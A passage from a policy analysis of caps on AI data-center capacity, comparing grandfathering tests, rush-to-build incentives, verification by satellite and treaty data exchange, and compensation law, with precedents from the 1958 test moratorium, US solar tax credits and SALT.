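| Energized hall | $10m | $3m | 43% | $0.8m | 17% |

If builders think there is a 10 percent chance of a cap, a test based on deposits or foundations encourages both token starts and early building. A test based on finished shells encourages only early building, and one based on live power encourages neither. With $1 billion, a company could pour foundations for about 3,300 MW or energize halls for 100 MW. A more expensive qualifying step therefore draws fewer starts, but those starts produce real buildings, whereas most starts under a cheap test are tokens.

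These results depend heavily on the assumption that a large site earns $4 million more per megawatt than several small ones. If the difference were only $1 million, the speculator would need a 23 percent chance of a cap, rather than 7 percent, to justify pouring a foundation. A cap therefore invites less of a rush if companies still have good options below it.

If a government publishes a cap with a cut-off date six months away, the probability that a cap takes effect might jump from 10 percent to 90, and every act in the table becomes worth doing for both kinds of builder. Time and equipment then limit builders more than cost does.

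### How stopping and backdating change the sum

Under a stop rule, only running chips are safe, so owners hurry to finish. If the rule takes effect when an owner's hall is energized but has no chips in it, the owner loses $7 million per megawatt: $3 million in wasted spending and $4 million in missed profit. The owner would therefore pay up to $7 million per megawatt, or $1.75 billion for a 250 MW hall, for faster delivery and night shifts if they got the chips running in time.

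An owner with bare land and six months' notice can't finish in time, so it has no reason to start. A rule that stops construction after a notice period should therefore lead to few new sites but a large rush to add computing capacity at existing ones, which is a drawback for a safety measure. If the government stops work on the day it announces the cap, owners can rush only if they guess beforehand that a cap is coming.

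If the cut-off date is in the past, any rush has to happen before the cap is announced, when a cap still seems unlikely. This removes most of the incentive to take expensive steps, but not cheap ones. The early builder needed less than a 1 percent chance of a cap to justify bringing a foundation forward by a year. Speculators need a higher chance, especially if they expect a long wait. If the cap is five years away, $4 million is worth about $2.7 million today, and the chance of a cap at which they break even on a foundation rises from 7 percent to 10 percent. Backdating therefore works best with a test that costs more to meet than a foundation.

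### Dana's race to develop

In *Natural Preservation and the Race to Develop*, the legal scholar David Dana (1995) made the classic version of this argument about land that governments may later protect from development. He argued that an owner who expects new limits without compensation has a reason to build sooner. Environmentalists usually opposed paying landowners because they thought governments would protect less land if they had to pay for it. Dana replied that payment might save more land, because owners who expected compensation wouldn't hurry to build before the rules changed.

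He was also concerned that a race to develop takes away the years a society needs to decide whether it would rather have the building or the land. Governments considering a compute cap need time too, since many are still unsure how dangerous large AI systems are. A rush to build would leave them with more large sites to argue about before they had made up their minds.

Dana compares four remedies and doesn't call any of them best in all cases. A legislature could promise to pay for losses after it regulates, or courts could require such payments under the constitution. A government could also pay the owners of undeveloped land before regulating it, or tax development.

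Paying people in advance not to build suits a wetland better than a data center. A wetland is in one place and has an owner, but a gigawatt data center could be built almost anywhere with power, so nothing naturally limits how many people could ask for such payments.

A tax would be better suited to discouraging speculative building. Suppose a government charged $1 million per megawatt on every new foundation at a site above the proposed cap and kept the money whether or not the cap passed. The speculator would gain $3 million per megawatt instead of $4 million if the cap passed, and lose $1.3 million instead of $0.3 million if it didn't. To break even, the speculator would need the cap to have a 30 percent chance of passing, up from 7 percent. The tax would also fall on companies that weren't trying to beat the cap, and a legislature that could pass the tax quickly might well be able to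 pass the cap instead.

### Governments have their own reasons to hurry

Governments may join the rush instead of restraining it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists ways states could lose the ability to restrain AI development. One is that states expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile computing capacity first, to keep some of it unmonitored afterward. Barnett, who works at MIRI, offers this as a possibility and doesn't estimate how large such a buildup would be.

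A government negotiating a treaty also has a reason to build openly. If the treaty bases each country's limit on what it has on the cut-off date, every extra data hall raises that limit. SALT I let the Soviet Union finish dozens of silos on this principle. A government can also make rushing cheaper for its companies by speeding up permits, lending money or giving up public land. This both reduces what companies stand to waste by rushing and raises the value of what they build.

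These two motives call for different safeguards. A state that wants a larger baseline will show inspectors everything it has and perhaps exaggerate, while a state that wants a secret reserve will show them less. A generous exemption for existing sites might reduce hoarding a little, because states could keep more computing legally, but it would reward building for the baseline. A strict rule would discourage building for the baseline but might increase hoarding a little.

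Barnett recommends that governments start identifying stockpiles of AI chips now, at home and abroad. An early count would help with both problems, because it would give negotiators a baseline taken before anyone had a reason to inflate it. He also warns that the situation may be effectively irreversible once chips have spread widely. Even if a cap leaves the halls built in a rush empty, there will still be demand for the chips.

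### The last weeks before the 1958 test moratorium

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons at the end of October 1958, as talks on a test ban were due to open. This was a stop rule with notice, so any device the laboratories had not fired by midnight on the last day would have to wait.

President Eisenhower approved a final series, Operation Hardtack II, that August, according to a history from the U.S. Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The laboratories carried out 37 tests in Nevada, 29 of them in October and four on the last day. Bad weather delayed one more past midnight, so they canceled it.

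The Soviet Union hurried too. It carried out 15 tests by 22 March 1958, none for the next six months, and 19 between 30 September and 25 October. It carried out two more on 1 and 3 November, after the Americans had stopped.

The United States carried out 77 nuclear tests in 1958, more than in its three previous record years combined, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997). But the coming moratorium doesn't explain all of them. The arms race was also already speeding up, according to the archive, and 35 of the tests belonged to a Pacific series that had begun in April. The 37 late tests in Nevada are the most likely to have been rushed to beat the moratorium.

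Most of these 77 tests look like ones that the laboratories carried out early. They carried out none between the start of the moratorium and September 1961. Spread over 1958, 1959 and 1960, the 77 tests average about 26 a year, slightly above the average for the three earlier record years, so the burst roughly made up for the gap that followed. The comparison is crude, because a growing program might have tested more each year without a moratorium.

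The laboratories also thought they faced a delay, not a permanent ban. The moratorium was supposed to last one year, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. A permanent rule would have made each last-minute test more valuable. In 1962, after both sides had resumed testing, the Americans carried out 96 tests, more than even in 1958. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, that year fell between the surprise Soviet resumption and the prospect of a permanent ban on atmospheric tests. The Americans were presumably both catching up and rushing to test before the ban.

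The size of the tests the United States and the Soviet Union could carry out at short notice depended on where they could test. The largest of the late American tests in Nevada had a yield of 22 kilotons, while the Pacific series earlier that year had reached 9.3 megatons. In October, the Soviet Union tested a 2.9-megaton device at its Arctic range. A country with a range ready could set off very large explosions within a few weeks. AI builders would probably divide in the same way, between those with a powered site ready for chips and those who still need land.

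### How American solar developers beat a deadline

The closest precedent for a finish rule with a future cut-off date is the end of American tax credits for wind and solar power. A law signed on 4 July 2025 let projects keep the credits if construction began by 4 July 2026. Those projects had to finish by the end of the fourth calendar year after the one in which they started. Any project that started later had to be in service by the end of 2027.

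Developers could easily decide whether to qualify, because the law had already passed and the probability that it would take effect was close to 100 percent. A large solar farm with panels that follow the sun costs about $1.06 million per megawatt, according to the *Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026* (2026) by the Solar Energy Industries Association, a trade group, and the research firm Wood Mackenzie. A 30 percent credit is therefore worth about $318,000 per megawatt. Under the most convenient of the old tests, a developer could qualify by spending 5 percent of the cost, or $53,000 per megawatt, and that money would buy equipment for the project. Almost any developer with a plausible site had reason to qualify.

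**The tax authority tried to tighten the test.** Three days after signing the law, President Trump ordered the Treasury to stop developers from artificially accelerating or manipulating their eligibility. In August, the tax authority's *Notice 2025-42* (IRS, 2025) removed the 5 percent option for wind and for all but small solar projects. According to the accounting firm EY (2025), developers could still use this cheap test until 2 September, 18 days after the notice and eight weeks after the president's order.

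From then on, developers had to start "physical work of a significant nature". The notice counts digging or pouring a wind turbine's foundation, or installing the racks that hold solar panels. It excludes planning, financing, permits, test drilling and clearing the site. Factory work counts if the developer has already signed a binding contract and the seller doesn't normally keep the part in stock, so building a made-to-order transformer could qualify a project before any work began on the site.

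This is probably only slightly stricter than the old test. The president had asked for limits on easy ways to qualify unless a developer had built a "substantial portion" of the project. The IRS repeated that aim but set no minimum amount of work or spending. It also treats several facilities as one if they operate as a single project, so starting work on one can qualify them all. Under a similar rule, laying the foundation of one building on the example campus could qualify all four.

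The test also proved hard to defend in court. On 6 June 2026, a federal court threw out the notice because the IRS had not adequately explained such a significant change, according to EY's *District Court vacates IRS notice that eliminated safe harbor* (2026). The plaintiffs included environmental groups, a city and a tribal corporation, as Bloomberg Government's *U.S. District Court Vacates IRS Notice Eliminating Five Percent Safe Harbor* (2026) reports. The ruling restored the five percent safe harbor four weeks before the deadline. An analyst at Mizuho told Hering and Errick (2026), writing for S&P Global, that he saw no huge benefit from the ruling. Most large developers had qualified long before it. A legislature that wants a strict test for a compute cap should write the test into the law, where a court can't overturn it because an agency explained a policy change badly.

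### Six years of projects, but no building boom

Wood Mackenzie estimates that developers qualified between 216 and 240 GW of large solar projects, measured by the output of the panels. SEIA forecasts that companies will complete about that much, 217 GW, in the six years from 2026 through 2031. Some of the qualified projects must have started before the law passed, and the estimate includes them without giving a separate figure. The tax-credit marketplace Crux put the total lower, at 170 GW in February 2026, according to Utility Dive.

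Most developers acted before the final deadline. Five months after the law passed, 76 percent of the solar projects and 86 percent of the wind projects due by the end of 2028 had qualified, according to a survey by the power marketplace LevelTen Energy, reported by Latitude Media. In *The US solar industry has a robust pipeline*, Gaston (2026) writes that most of the large solar capacity qualified before the end of 2025 because projects starting later would face new restrictions on foreign suppliers. The developer OCI Energy started construction on six projects in 2025 and nine in the first five months of 2026, according to Hering and Errick.

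Solar completions hardly moved. The industry installed 43.2 GW in 2025, including rooftops, and Gaston expects about 43 GW a year through 2031. It therefore looks doubtful that the deadline will raise total building over four years, as PV Tech earlier claimed it might. Some projects probably did speed up. In the second quarter of 2026, developers completed 61 percent more large-scale solar than a year earlier, which SEIA attributes to a race to get qualified projects running before the credits end. But SEIA's forecast for large projects through 2031 rose by only 7.5 GW that quarter, partly because of this race and partly because SEIA had better information about which projects had qualified.

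The deadline may have slowed construction in the short run. Solar installations fell 14 percent in 2025, and large-scale building dropped nearly 40 percent between the third and fourth quarters. SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report 2025 Year in Review* explains that the new rules gave developers less reason to connect projects by the end of the year and more reason to start new ones. Under a foundation test, an AI company with a limited number of construction crews might similarly move them from a nearly finished hall to pour concrete at five other sites.

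Developers will probably build less solar than if the tax credits had continued. E&E News' *5 questions answered as solar tax credits phase out* reports that the expected 40 GW or so a year is below the level reached with the credits in place. But developers will build more than if Congress had ended the credits overnight. One consultant told Utility Dive that a 200 MW solar farm could sell power for $40 to $45 per megawatt-hour with a 30 percent credit but would need a price in the mid-to-high $60s without one. Some buyers would refuse to pay that much. A Wood Mackenzie forecast in PV Tech's *US solar and wind to be 100GW lower by 2030* roughly indicates how many projects depend on the credits.

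A finish rule for AI would need the same two comparisons, one with no cap and one with a strict stop rule. Most of the exempt building is work that companies would have done later without a cap, but a strict stop rule would have prevented all of the building above the cap.

Wind developers qualified much less capacity, about 16 GW on land and 7 GW offshore, according to Hering and Errick. That is less than a third of what they plan to build by 2030. They faced the same deadline and test as solar developers, so something else held them back, and permits are a likely reason. S&P Global's *Permitting obstacles impede renewables rush ahead of US tax credit deadlines* (2026) describes federal, state and local obstacles for both industries, and SEIA estimates that they affect 30 percent of early-stage solar projects.

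Home solar is a clearer example of companies and buyers acting early to beat a deadline. The credit for systems that homeowners buy themselves expired at the end of 2025, with no four-year period to finish. Residential installations grew 6 percent in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, which SEIA attributes partly to early purchases. They fell 12 percent in the second quarter, and SEIA expects a 23 percent drop for the year before growth returns in 2027. Part of the drop comes from purchases having been made early. The rest comes from people who don't want panels at full price and from installers who have had trouble switching from sales to leasing.

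The rush to build data centers above the cap could be stronger than the rush to build solar farms. A solar developer that misses the deadline can still build and charge more for the power, but an AI company that misses the exemption can't run its site above the cap. Many projects could join the rush, because in November 2026 builders had not yet started most of the American capacity due in 2028. If Congress announced a foundation test with a year's notice, the owners of that capacity would be the first to pour foundations, at least for sites above the cap.

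### What would slow AI builders down

Once a cap looks certain, the limits on a rush to build are mostly physical, and they barely affect the steps that need the fewest resources. Laying a foundation takes excavators, concrete and a crew, and ordering chips takes even less. While chips are scarce, extra orders would lengthen the waiting list without increasing that month's production. If a chip order were enough for an exemption, there would be no physical limit on the number of exemptions.

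In the short run, a rush to get chips delivered to buildings would mainly change who gets them, because the few companies that make AI chips and their memory can't suddenly double their output to meet a date set by Congress. Owners of oversized sites would bid against owners of smaller ones, and the largest campuses would end up with a bigger share of the same output. That would defeat part of the cap's purpose even though total computing had hardly changed.

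With more notice, the total supply of chips could also grow. A treaty that took three years to ratify would give chip makers time to increase production to meet higher demand.

If the test required a new hall to have power, getting that power would probably be the main obstacle for owners rushing to qualify. Large transformers and grid connections typically take two years or more, and even a site with its own turbines takes about 18 months. With six months' notice, the owners who could power a new hall in time would mostly be those who had already ordered the equipment, plus a few very fast builders such as SpaceX. Many more could do it with three years' notice, including some who started with only bare land.

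Solar developers faced similar limits. An executive at Silicon Ranch told Hering and Errick that his industry was rushing to complete projects but could not speed up design, permits, grid upgrades or construction. Developers could still rush to qualify, because the test required little of that work.

The solar rules also show how a poor choice of what counts as starting construction could make shortages worse. A month before the deadline, PV Tech reported that developers were getting "creative and risky", and that equipment made for a specific project gave them a better claim to have started. If a compute cap also counted a made-to-order transformer as a start, speculators would order transformers for sites they might never build, and hospitals, factories and smaller data centers would wait longer for theirs. Drafters should avoid counting any act that uses up scarce equipment unless the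 owner has to install the equipment and switch it on.

Lenders might restrain the speculators, but only from the expensive construction steps. A bank would want a tenant before it financed a $2.5 billion energized hall. Few technology companies would need a loan to pour the foundation of a 250 MW building, since the foundation costs $75 million at the illustrative price.

### Ranking the rules

The list below ranks the rules from the largest likely rush to the smallest, measured by the megawatts owners would try to qualify. It assumes a future cut-off date comes about a year after the announcement. The order is a judgment based on the builder's sum and the two American precedents, and the middle places are the least certain. A stop rule with notice ranks fairly low because few sites could finish in time, though it might add more running chips before the deadline than a foundation test would.

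| Rank | Rule | Likely rush | What owners hurry to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finish rule, chip order or deposit, future date | Almost unlimited | Sign contracts and pay refundable deposits |
| 2 | Finish rule, foundation, future date | Several years' worth of projects | Pour foundations, many for buildings that may never follow |
| 3 | Finish rule, finished shell, future date | Large, mostly planned buildings moved forward | Put up shells before power or chips are available |
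| 4 | Finish rule, energized hall, future date | Moderate, limited by power equipment | Install turbines and transformers |
| 5 | Stop rule with a year's notice | Fewer sites, but more computing at each | Fill nearly finished halls with chips |
| 6 | Finish rule, foundation, past date | None after the announcement, a slow one before it | Pour foundations early on land they already meant to use |
| 7 | Stop rule from the day of the announcement | Smallest, based on guesses and leaks | Open nearly finished halls a little sooner |

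## Proving what stood on the cut-off date

A past cut-off date or a strict test discourages a rush to build only if someone can later establish what stood on a site on the cut-off date. A national regulator can demand documents and send inspectors, but a foreign government checking on a treaty partner may have little more than satellite images, public records and whatever the partner hands over.

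### Reading a construction site from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the stages an analyst can follow: clearing, the layout of the halls, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning. In a dispute about a cut-off date, the relevant images are old ones, which are easier to get than new ones.

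But the archive has gaps. For a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the sharp images in the study jump from 16 November 2024, when builders were starting a road, to 3 April 2025, when they had laid part of the foundations. If the cut-off date were in February, neither image would show whether builders had started the foundations in time. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images more often, which could narrow the gap, but at ten meters to a pixel they are better for spotting cleared land or a large roof than fresh concrete.

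A government that knows the cut-off date in advance can order images for that week. A recent sharp image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $5,000 each, photographing all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost about half a million dollars, a tiny fraction of the cost of one building.

Estimating a building's capacity is harder than identifying its roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that researchers count the cooling units around a building and estimate each unit's cooling capacity from its type, size and fans. They then divide the total by an allowance for heat that doesn't come from the computers to estimate the IT power the building could support.

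When Epoch AI compared its model's estimates with other available figures, the estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of those figures. This comparison favors the model, because the researchers had adjusted it using the same data. More broadly, they estimate that 80 percent of their power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site they put at 500 MW could easily be anywhere from about 360 to 700 MW, so the estimate alone couldn't show whether it exceeded a 500 MW cap.

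Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI's model for cooling towers gave 1.5 GW for a building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because the units were actually air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI therefore compares its results with permits and company statements where it can. For each building at Abilene, it had six estimates of total facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW.

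Satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They warn that this figure rests on a single analysis, in which image-reading software found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. A 500 MW site is far above that level. But the strictest proposed outright limit, 10,000 H100s, corresponds to about 10 MW, so a facility at that limit would be at the edge of what satellites can find.

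Half-built data centers may also be harder to recognize than running ones. Builders usually install the cooling equipment, backup generators and substation late, and a shell without them might look like a warehouse on the cut-off date.

Public trackers also miss many sites. Koopmanschap and Barten matched only 15 percent of frontier AI chips to specific buildings, using older data from Epoch AI. Epoch AI now estimates that its database covers 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in use as of 6 November 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first is a share of chips and the second a share of computing capacity. Many of the missing sites are probably too small for a 500 MW cap to affect, but outsiders alone could not safely compile the list of exempt sites.

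### What each qualifying act leaves behind

| Qualifying act | Best evidence | Can another state see it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Dated filing at the permit office | Only if the office publishes it | The state seeking the exemption may keep the records |
| Foundation | Dated image and building plans | Yes | Its purpose may be unclear |
| Finished shell | Dated image | Yes, easily | It may be a warehouse |
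| Energized hall | Utility approval and meter readings | Partly, from substations and cooling units | Equipment can be in place but not connected |
| Installed racks | Inspection, delivery receipts and power history | No | A later visitor can't see when they arrived |
| Chip order | Contract, bank records and supplier accounts | No | Buyer and seller can backdate a contract |

Permit applications can include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. An air permit often lists the backup generators, whose total capacity suggests how much power the owner plans to use. At the largest sites, however, backup capacity is increasingly smaller than peak demand.

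Permits also record only what officials allowed, which may differ from what the owner built. At Colossus, Elon Musk's company's older Memphis site, the permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

Company announcements are even weaker evidence. On 21 April 2025, Khazna, the developer in Ajman, announced that the "steel structures" were complete. The image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, but the steel visible in later images was only nearing completion around August.

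A utility's records are the best evidence of live power, because the utility has its own reasons to measure what it sells. In May 2025, the Memphis utility said publicly that Colossus was receiving 150 MW and was due to get another 150 MW that fall. A regulator could ask for the meter readings from the cut-off date. If the owner generates its own power, the regulator could ask for the gas supplier's records instead.

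Missing chillers, which can be spotted from outside, are good evidence that a hall can't run at full load. In September 2025, an executive said the first 50 MW building at Nebius's New Jersey campus was about to be delivered. That month, Knuhtsen and colleagues saw only enough chillers for 25 MW being installed on the roof, and workers were still installing the rest on 15 December. Even a full set of chillers wouldn't prove that the building had power.

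Ordinary satellite cameras can't photograph racks through a roof. Images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows the owner plans to install, and thermal cameras might later show which halls give off heat. An inspector who counts every rack six months after the cut-off date will still need receipts and power records to establish when the racks arrived.

Chip orders are nearly invisible to another state. Bank payments are harder to backdate than contracts, but they are confidential, and the supplier may be in a third country.

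### A quarrel over projects in plain sight

The dispute between Sightline Climate and SemiAnalysis shows how hard it is to classify projects even when nobody is trying to hide them. On 1 April 2026, Bloomberg published Sightline's estimate that only about 5 GW of the 12 GW expected in the United States that year was under construction. Other outlets soon turned this into a claim that half the capacity was canceled or delayed.

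Knuhtsen and colleagues disputed the 5 GW figure and also argued that Sightline had probably tracked mainly large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed. Their forecast of what the largest technology companies would build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent over the previous six months. Outsiders can't easily check this because SemiAnalysis does not disclose all its methods.

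Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW campus in Texas, but by June 2026 it had broken ground on only 50 MW and still had no shell. The site's capacity under construction therefore depends on the definition. It was 1,200 MW if one counts the whole plan, 50 MW if one counts the phase that had broken ground, and zero if a building needs a shell to count. Some public estimates had all 1.2 GW coming online in 2026.

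SemiAnalysis considers a project past its riskiest stage once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power source, and approved permits. This is a sensible way to judge whether a project will be built, but the evidence for all three is mainly documents. The firm also visits sites and asks regulators for papers that nobody has digitized, but a rival government may not be able to do either.

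### The Soviet silos of 1973

SALT I let the Soviet Union finish the roughly 90 missile silos it had under construction, but not start more. In early 1973, the Soviets began building new silos, according to a Defense Department paper that Connor (1976) circulated in *SALT Compliance*. If the new silos were for missiles, building them broke the agreement.

President Nixon raised the matter with Leonid Brezhnev that June. The Soviet government replied that the silos were launch-control posts, from which crews would command missiles in other silos. Officials in Washington had already suspected this but could not confirm it.

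Odeen (1973) told Henry Kissinger in *SALT Intelligence* that the CIA had looked for a step the Soviets could take to prove it early in the 18 to 24 months of construction. The CIA's conclusions are blacked out in the published memo.

Later intelligence persuaded the Americans that the Soviets were probably telling the truth. The Americans had counted every silo under construction when the agreement was signed as a missile launcher, but the intelligence also suggested that some were launch-control posts, so the American baseline had probably been too high.

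American officials still worried that the Soviets might convert the new silos into launchers. If construction continued in the same pattern across the whole Soviet force, this could add about 150 launchers. In early 1975, the United States took the issue to the Standing Consultative Commission, a private American-Soviet compliance forum. The Soviets repeated their explanation but did not agree to a visible design change that would rule out conversion.

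The issue was still open in January 1976. The United States closed it in early 1977, according to a State Department report printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The Americans had concluded that the Soviets were using the silos for launch control, but they never established that conversion was impossible, and they said they would keep watching.

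An AI treaty could face the same problem if an owner says a new hall is an ordinary cloud data center. The building might look much the same either way, and AI chips could arrive later. The silo dispute took about four years, while the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two, according to Epoch AI. The treaty would need a much faster procedure, and perhaps a rule that work on a disputed building must stop until the question is settled. Such a rule would let a rival delay legitimate projects, so the treaty should limit how many buildings each side can challenge and for how long.

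### Easy to see, or hard to fake

Sidney Graybeal, a former American member of the commission, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States shifted its focus from missiles to launchers around 1966. Launchers were easier to monitor. Drafters of a compute cap may prefer to count halls instead of chips for the same reason, even though the chips do the computing.

The visible steps in building a data center are often the cheap ones. A satellite can photograph a foundation but not a paid chip order, which costs the owner far more. Deposits on power equipment are also hard to see. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10 to 15 percent in advance to hold a place in the queue.

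For a treaty, the best compromise is probably to require a finished shell with its permanent cooling equipment and substation in place. Another state can photograph all of this, and building it costs far more than laying a foundation. An owner could still put up empty chiller casings, so inspectors should be able to visit. A national law could use the stricter test of live power, because the regulator can get the meter readings.

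The treaty should also restrict covers over construction. The United States covered its missile silos with shelters of about 2,700 square feet during modernization, and the Soviets complained that these hid the work. The Americans said the shelters were only for protection from the weather. They cut the shelters' size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979.

### A list exchanged at signature

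Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if governments exchanged lists of exempt sites when they signed. For each site, the list could give the boundary, the construction stage and planned megawatts of every building, and images from the cut-off date. A building missing from the list would have no exemption. Inspectors could check the listed sites and would need to search only for those a government had left out.

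Both sides have to agree on a list of what stood on the cut-off date. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty exempted equipment at "current" test ranges. Just before the treaty talks ended, the Americans gave the Soviets a list of both countries' ranges, and the Soviets neither confirmed nor denied that it was complete. In October 1975, the Soviets installed a new radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, a site that was not on the list. They said that a range had existed there when the treaty was signed, and an older radar at the site made this plausible. Both sides eventually accepted Kamchatka as a test range. An agreed list in 1972 would have avoided the argument.

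Later treaties required each side to declare data on its weapons. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never in force, included a database of strategic weapons for the commission to maintain. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the two sides exchanged data on individual missile sites, and inspectors visited to check the initial figures.

A government would have a reason to list empty land as construction sites, so the other governments would need a month or two to compare its list with their own images and request visits. For chip orders, each government could give the treaty secretariat sealed copies of the contracts, to be opened only in a dispute. This would prevent anyone from inventing a contract after the treaty was signed. It would not prove that an earlier date on a contract was genuine, so it would work best if the cut-off date were the day of signing.

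Even at known sites, governments would have to judge partial work. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* covered 67 old launchers that the Soviets should have finished dismantling by early October 1976. At least 39 fully met the agreed procedures. For another 20, the work was essentially complete, but some equipment remained at the sites. Graybeal thought monitoring every detail of nearly dismantled sites wasted effort that intelligence agencies could use elsewhere.

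A list for data centers should therefore use a few broad stages that inspectors can tell apart. On the example campus, dated images could show that C had a roof and D had foundations, and the utility could confirm that B had power. But someone would have to go inside B around the cut-off date to record that half its racks were missing.

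## Who bears the loss when a site is stopped

Under a stop rule, the owner and its lenders bear the first loss on buildings that may not open, unless the government repays them. A finish rule spares them this loss but leaves the public with more of the risk that the cap aims to reduce.

### What a stopped building costs

The illustrative prices behind the builder's sum give a rough idea of the amounts for one 250 MW building.

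| Stage when work stops | Spent so far | Lost after reuse or resale |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | $75 million | $75 million |
| Finished shell | $500 million | $250 million |
| Energized hall without chips | $2.5 billion | $750 million |
| Energized hall with its chips delivered | $10.3 billion | About $985 million |

The loss grows more slowly than the spending because the most expensive parts are the easiest to sell. The last row assumes the chips resell for 97 percent of their price. If a glut cut that to 70 percent, the owner would lose about $2.3 billion on the chips alone.

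The developer, the chip owner and the AI company that uses the chips are often different companies. If a cap stopped an unfinished building at the Ohio campus that OpenAI plans to lease, Nvidia's guarantee would not yet apply, and the loss would probably fall first on the developer and any lenders. Whether OpenAI owed anything would depend on the lease.

Other electricity customers could also lose money if a utility built lines for a gigawatt and could sell only half of that capacity. Virginia's maximum collateral for a 250 MW building is more than the owner of building C would lose on its shell. New York's July order directs state agencies to consider a fund, paid for partly by developers, to protect against stranded assets (equipment that customers no longer need), according to Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). A cap should specify whether a utility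 may keep the collateral when the government, rather than the customer, ends the project.

### When American law requires payment

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". A rule that restricts property can count as a taking even if the government never occupies the land. But the usual remedy is money, whereas a vested right lets the owner finish building. Claims against the federal government typically go to the Court of Federal Claims, which awards money and generally can't order the government to lift a restriction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023). The owner of C could therefore receive compensation while the building stays empty.

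If a rule leaves land with no economically viable use, the government normally has to pay, however good its reasons. C would probably fail this test because it could hold ordinary servers. Courts would then turn to the factors from *Penn Central*, a Supreme Court case of 1978:

- how much the rule costs the owner;
- how far it upsets the expectations on which the owner invested;
- whether it resembles a physical invasion or a public program that spreads benefits and burdens.

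In Penn Central v. New York City, the city had refused to allow a 53-story tower above Grand Central Terminal. The terminal's owner lost, partly because it could still earn a reasonable return from the station and could transfer its building rights to other sites. A facility cap would similarly let a data center's owner keep running the halls already in operation and install its remaining chips elsewhere.

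Courts compare what the owner lost with what it kept, looking at the property as a whole. This weakens the claim of the example campus's owner, since A and B would still be earning money. A developer that owned only C would have a much stronger claim for the same loss. Companies might therefore put each hall on its own lot under its own subsidiary, although judges also consider the land's physical features and how local law treats it.

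A developer's claim for compensation is stronger if the government made an explicit promise. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that disclosing a company's trade secrets could be a taking if the company had submitted them while a statute guaranteed confidentiality. An ordinary building permit guarantees much less about computing capacity than a signed agreement to let a campus reach a gigawatt, so the agreement would be more expensive for the government to break.

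Governments have more freedom to impose a temporary pause. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), landowners challenged a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe, as the Environmental Law Institute's *Supreme Court Bolsters Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* (2002) recounts. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking. Justice Stevens wrote that paying for every delay would make routine government "prohibitively expensive or encourage hasty decision-making", according to CP&DR's *U.S. Supreme Court Hands Planners A Clear Victory* (2002).

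The ruling would help a government that froze construction while it wrote a cap, but it would protect the cap itself less because the cap has no end date. The owner of a data hall could also argue that a 32-month delay causes it a greater loss than it caused the owner of an empty lakeside lot, because the chips it planned to install would be out of date.

If the owner won, it would normally get fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would have paid. This could be far more than the owner had spent. If a large site brings $4 million of extra profit per megawatt, as assumed earlier, a buyer might have paid up to $1.5 billion for the $500 million shell. However, courts exclude speculative uses from that value and usually refuse to award compensation for indirect losses.

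### What developers have asked for

RCM Hill's suit against Hill County, Texas, shows how far a claim can exceed the money spent. The company said it had spent more than $1 million and 16 months obtaining about 800 acres, according to Lakelander's *Developer sues over data center moratorium* (2026). It put the county's potential liability at more than $100 million. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) explains that the company argued both for a total loss and for a taking under *Penn Central*, because the moratorium had made its rights to buy the land worthless. The company later dropped the suit, so no court decided what the claim was worth.

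In Minnesota, the developer Eagan Capital is asking for only $50,000 and argues that the city of Eagan had no authority to impose its pause on data centers, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026).

The law firm Vorys advises that a moratorium may be vulnerable as a taking even where the developer has no vested right. A strict qualifying act would therefore reduce the number of buildings that owners could finish, but owners of the stopped buildings might still have claims for compensation.

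### Germany's bill for closing reactors early

Germany had a similar dispute over nuclear power. In 2002 it gave each reactor a fixed amount of electricity to produce before closing. In late 2010 parliament added enough to keep the reactors running for an average of 12 more years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, a new law that July canceled the extension and set fixed closing dates.

Power companies challenged Germany's nuclear phase-out law. In *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (6 December 2016), the Federal Constitutional Court held that the phase-out was not an expropriation, because the state had acquired nothing for itself or anyone else. It also held that the legislature could cancel the 12-year extension without paying its full value, because the companies had done nothing to earn the extension and had had little time to adapt to it.

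But the law was unconstitutional because it offered nothing for investments companies had made in reliance on the extension. The protected period began on 8 December 2010 according to the court's press release, or on 28 October 2010 according to a draft settlement contract from the environment ministry. It ended less than five months later, on 16 March 2011, when the ministry gave notice of a nuclear moratorium.

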